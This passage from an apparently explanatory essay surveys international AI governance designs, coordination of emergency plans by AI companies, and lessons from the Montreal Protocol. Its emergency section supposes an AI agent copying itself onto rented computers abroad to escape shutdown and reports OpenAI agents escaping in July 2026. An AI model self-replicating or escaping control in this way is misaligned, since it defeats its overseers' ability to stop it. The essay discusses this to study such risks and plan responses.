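The regional figure assumes three groups of 39 countries and two of 38. These groups contain 3,629 pairs of countries, and the pairs among their five representatives add ten more. The ten core countries form 45 pairs, and each of the other 183 countries adds one link to the core.

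A hub takes the fewest resources to run, but it gives one member a lot of influence, and the others may copy its mistakes. Britain coordinates the network of institutes, and the American institute has shaped much of the network's content. NIST, the standards agency that houses the American institute, wrote that the consensus from the San Diego meeting reflected many of the institute's efforts, including its draft guide to automated tests. NIST has an obvious reason to claim this, but the network's July 2026 guidance does build on a NIST document.

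Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, prefer to build agreement in tiers, starting with a core group of countries and working outward. The right core depends on the subject. For military AI, they think it must be the United States and China, because no wider consensus is possible without them. The OECD Principles spread roughly this way, from OECD members and a few partners to the G20. But countries in the outer tiers did not write the rules. Roberts and colleagues note that some states have refused to ratify earlier Council of Europe conventions because they had no part in drafting them. These states pushed for a UN process instead.

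Regional groups let countries with similar problems settle their differences first. But a group can take a common position only where its members agree, as the Group of 77's silence on human rights suggested. The groups must then reconcile their positions with one another, and a bloc that has spent a year reaching a compromise will not want to reopen it.

### One institution or many

Cihon and colleagues studied the history of trade, environmental and other agreements, and found good arguments both for building one strong institution and for coordinating dozens of weak ones. If growth takes so many resources, that may be a reason to prefer a single institution.

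A central body can be powerful. For example, negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with the World Trade Organization's rules. A central body can also save money, especially for small countries and charities that cannot afford to send people to every meeting.

Central bodies are slow to set up and hard to change. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. Lobbyists can focus their efforts on a single institution, and if it fails publicly, it may discredit better proposals that come later. It also has to choose between strict rules and wide membership. Negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement so that an American president could join without the Senate's approval, and a later president withdrew.

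Having many forums lets governments and campaigners pick the one that suits them, which can help or hurt. Campaigners against landmines got their ban by moving to a new forum, but rich countries moved the rules on intellectual property from one organisation to another over the objections of developing countries. Cihon and colleagues concluded that a badly designed central body could be worse than fragmentation. They suggested first monitoring whether existing bodies conflict, coordinate and fill gaps, and then deciding whether to create a central one.

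By that test, the results are mixed. The shared definition of an AI system is a clear case of coordination. China's WAICO and the network of institutes could conflict if they develop different test methods. In September 2026, the heads of the UN panel and OpenAI were still asking for a fairly basic tool, a shared system for reporting AI incidents.

Roberts and colleagues are more doubtful about new institutions. They argue that governments distrust one another because they see AI as a source of economic and military advantage, and that international organisations already have too many members, too much inertia and overlapping tasks. They recommend strengthening the existing regime complex instead. The OECD could serve as a temporary source of expert guidance, perhaps on instructions from the G20, which has already delegated some international tax work to it.

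In 2024, Roberts and colleagues saw only a slim chance that governments would create several new AI institutions through a strong democratic procedure, yet in 2025 the UN General Assembly created both a scientific panel and a Dialogue. Neither received new money or any power to make rules, so Roberts and colleagues were largely right about *strong* institutions. Chesterman, who was the principal researcher for the UN's advisory body, writes that in 2024 governments were unwilling to attempt anything ambitious and lacked the money for it.

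### The case for many centres

Some researchers think having many institutions is an advantage. They favour polycentric governance, in which many decision-making centres act at once with none in charge. Faveri and colleagues base their case on the work of the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied shared water and fisheries and found that governments, private users and local associations could manage a resource jointly. Faveri and colleagues acknowledge that the many AI initiatives have few staff and no central coordinator, but still expect polycentric governance to suit AI better than a hierarchy.

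Kerry and colleagues compare overlapping efforts to the internet, where traffic can take another route if one connection fails. Such efforts also serve as natural experiments, since some will succeed and others will fail. This is attractive in principle, but people learn from an experiment only if somebody compares the results, and most rows of the table contain very little evidence of use.

The backup routes may also be less reliable than they look, because AI institutions share members, funders and even a chair. If five institutions each had a 30% chance of failing, and their failures were unrelated, the chance of all five failing would be 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. Shared ties make that chance higher. For example, the United States voted against appointing the UN panel and declined to put its name to the 2026 Safety Report, so a single change in US policy weakened both.

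Kerry and colleagues also cite Metcalfe's law, a rule of thumb that a network's value grows with the square of the number of points it connects. The value grows at nearly the same rate as the count of pairs, but this growth is a benefit. A test result becomes more valuable as more institutes can see it, while adding governments to a negotiation makes it harder to agree on a rule. This is a good argument for sharing information as widely as possible and negotiating rules in smaller groups.

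Chesterman thinks the debate over architecture neglects power. Reviewing a 600-page book by Maas, who co-wrote the 2020 paper, he counted more than 400 uses of the word "we". But those who could act on the book's proposals are mostly governments and company executives, and they may not want to. The UN's 2024 digital compact has the same difficulty. In it, governments *committed* to making their digital technology laws comply with human rights law but merely *called on* companies to respect human rights, and moving that request to a different institution would not make companies obey it.

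### Plans for when prevention fails

Institutions that usually work separately still need to act together in an emergency. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) examines the policies in which companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind explain when they would hold back a dangerous model. These policies contain clear triggers for action inside each company but give much less detail on what the company, its cloud providers and governments would do together if a dangerous system got out anyway.

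Mengesha blames incentives. A company that slows down or pays for standby staff bears the whole cost, while the benefits go to everyone, including its competitors. Companies also like to keep their plans vague, because a published trigger limits what managers can do later.

The proposed remedy is a registry run by a public authority. An independent panel would write scenarios, and companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do, and what resources they had set aside.

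Suppose an AI agent copies itself onto rented computers abroad. The developer plans to ask the cloud provider to switch the computers off, the provider plans to wait for a government order, and the government plans to consult the developer. Each plan is reasonable, but together they leave the agent running while the three organisations wait for one another. Someone comparing the plans in advance could spot this problem.

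Filing a plan requires little of a company, so Mengesha suggests that companies could post bonds that they would forfeit if they failed to act on their own triggers. The bonds would make the plans more credible, but they might also encourage companies to set triggers they never expect to reach, so the authority would have to be willing to reject weak plans.

The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 makes the problem look less theoretical. The UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) reports that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. The panel also warned that a local failure could spread across organisations and borders. A registry might have settled beforehand who should call whom, though it would not have fixed the neglected security.

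Mengesha argues that partial coordination can be better than none. This is very plausible for emergencies, because two cloud providers with compatible plans are useful even if a third refuses to take part. Restraint is harder to coordinate. Mengesha cites experiments in which players could contribute money to prevent a disaster. Cooperation collapsed when players did not know the threshold for disaster, even among those who preferred to cooperate. Mengesha also notes that Anthropic has left itself room to lower its safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without such safeguards. This is understandable for one company, but it means a single careless competitor could lead others to weaken their precautions.

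### What made the Montreal Protocol different

Universal agreements sometimes work very well. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, states phased out CFCs and other chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Chesterman calls it arguably the most successful environmental agreement in history. All 142 developing countries had completed the phase-out by 2010, according to the International Science Council.

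The Montreal Protocol succeeded even though the science was unsettled when governments negotiated it. *World Ozone Day*, published by the German development research institute IDOS, notes that in the 1980s scientists had not settled whether some of the chemicals damaged the ozone layer, or exactly how ultraviolet radiation would affect people. Governments negotiated the protocol within two years of the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole. Scientists agree fairly clearly about climate change, yet governments still struggle to act on it. Disagreement among AI researchers is therefore an obstacle, but perhaps not a decisive one.

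The protocol's incentives were probably more important. Its members restricted trade with countries that had not ratified it, so staying out was expensive. Developing countries got extra time to comply, and a fund that they governed equally with the donors helped with their costs. GESDA's *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago* puts the fund at $4 billion by 2019. It also quotes Frank Biermann, a professor of sustainability governance, who says it is still unclear whether the money or the trade restrictions mattered more.

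AI has one of Montreal's advantages, because a few companies dominate the most advanced models, as a few once dominated ozone-depleting chemicals. But it lacks several others:

- **A substitute.** Chemical companies could switch to selling replacements for CFCs. A developer that holds back a dangerous model may have nothing safer to sell that does the same work.
- **A simple measure.** Officials could count tonnes of CFCs, but nobody has an agreed unit for dangerous AI capabilities.
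- **Low strategic stakes.** No government thought that CFCs would decide a war.
- **Effective trade restrictions.** Customs officers can stop a shipment of refrigerators more easily than a copy of an open-weight model. Countries that refused to trade with American AI companies might also hurt themselves more than the United States.
- **Money.** The $3 billion fund that Guterres requested has no clear record of any pledges.

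Of these, money is the easiest for governments to supply, and it would give poorer countries a reason to join an agreement even without trade restrictions. It would do little to persuade the United States or China.

The Montreal Protocol also had the side effect of encouraging manufacturers to replace CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but are potent greenhouse gases. Governments took almost three decades to agree on an amendment to deal with them. Cihon and colleagues attribute the delay to the lack of any central authority over overlapping environmental treaties. An AI agreement could easily go wrong in a similar way. If one body fined companies for every serious incident while another relied on them to report incidents voluntarily, companies might report fewer incidents without AI becoming any safer.
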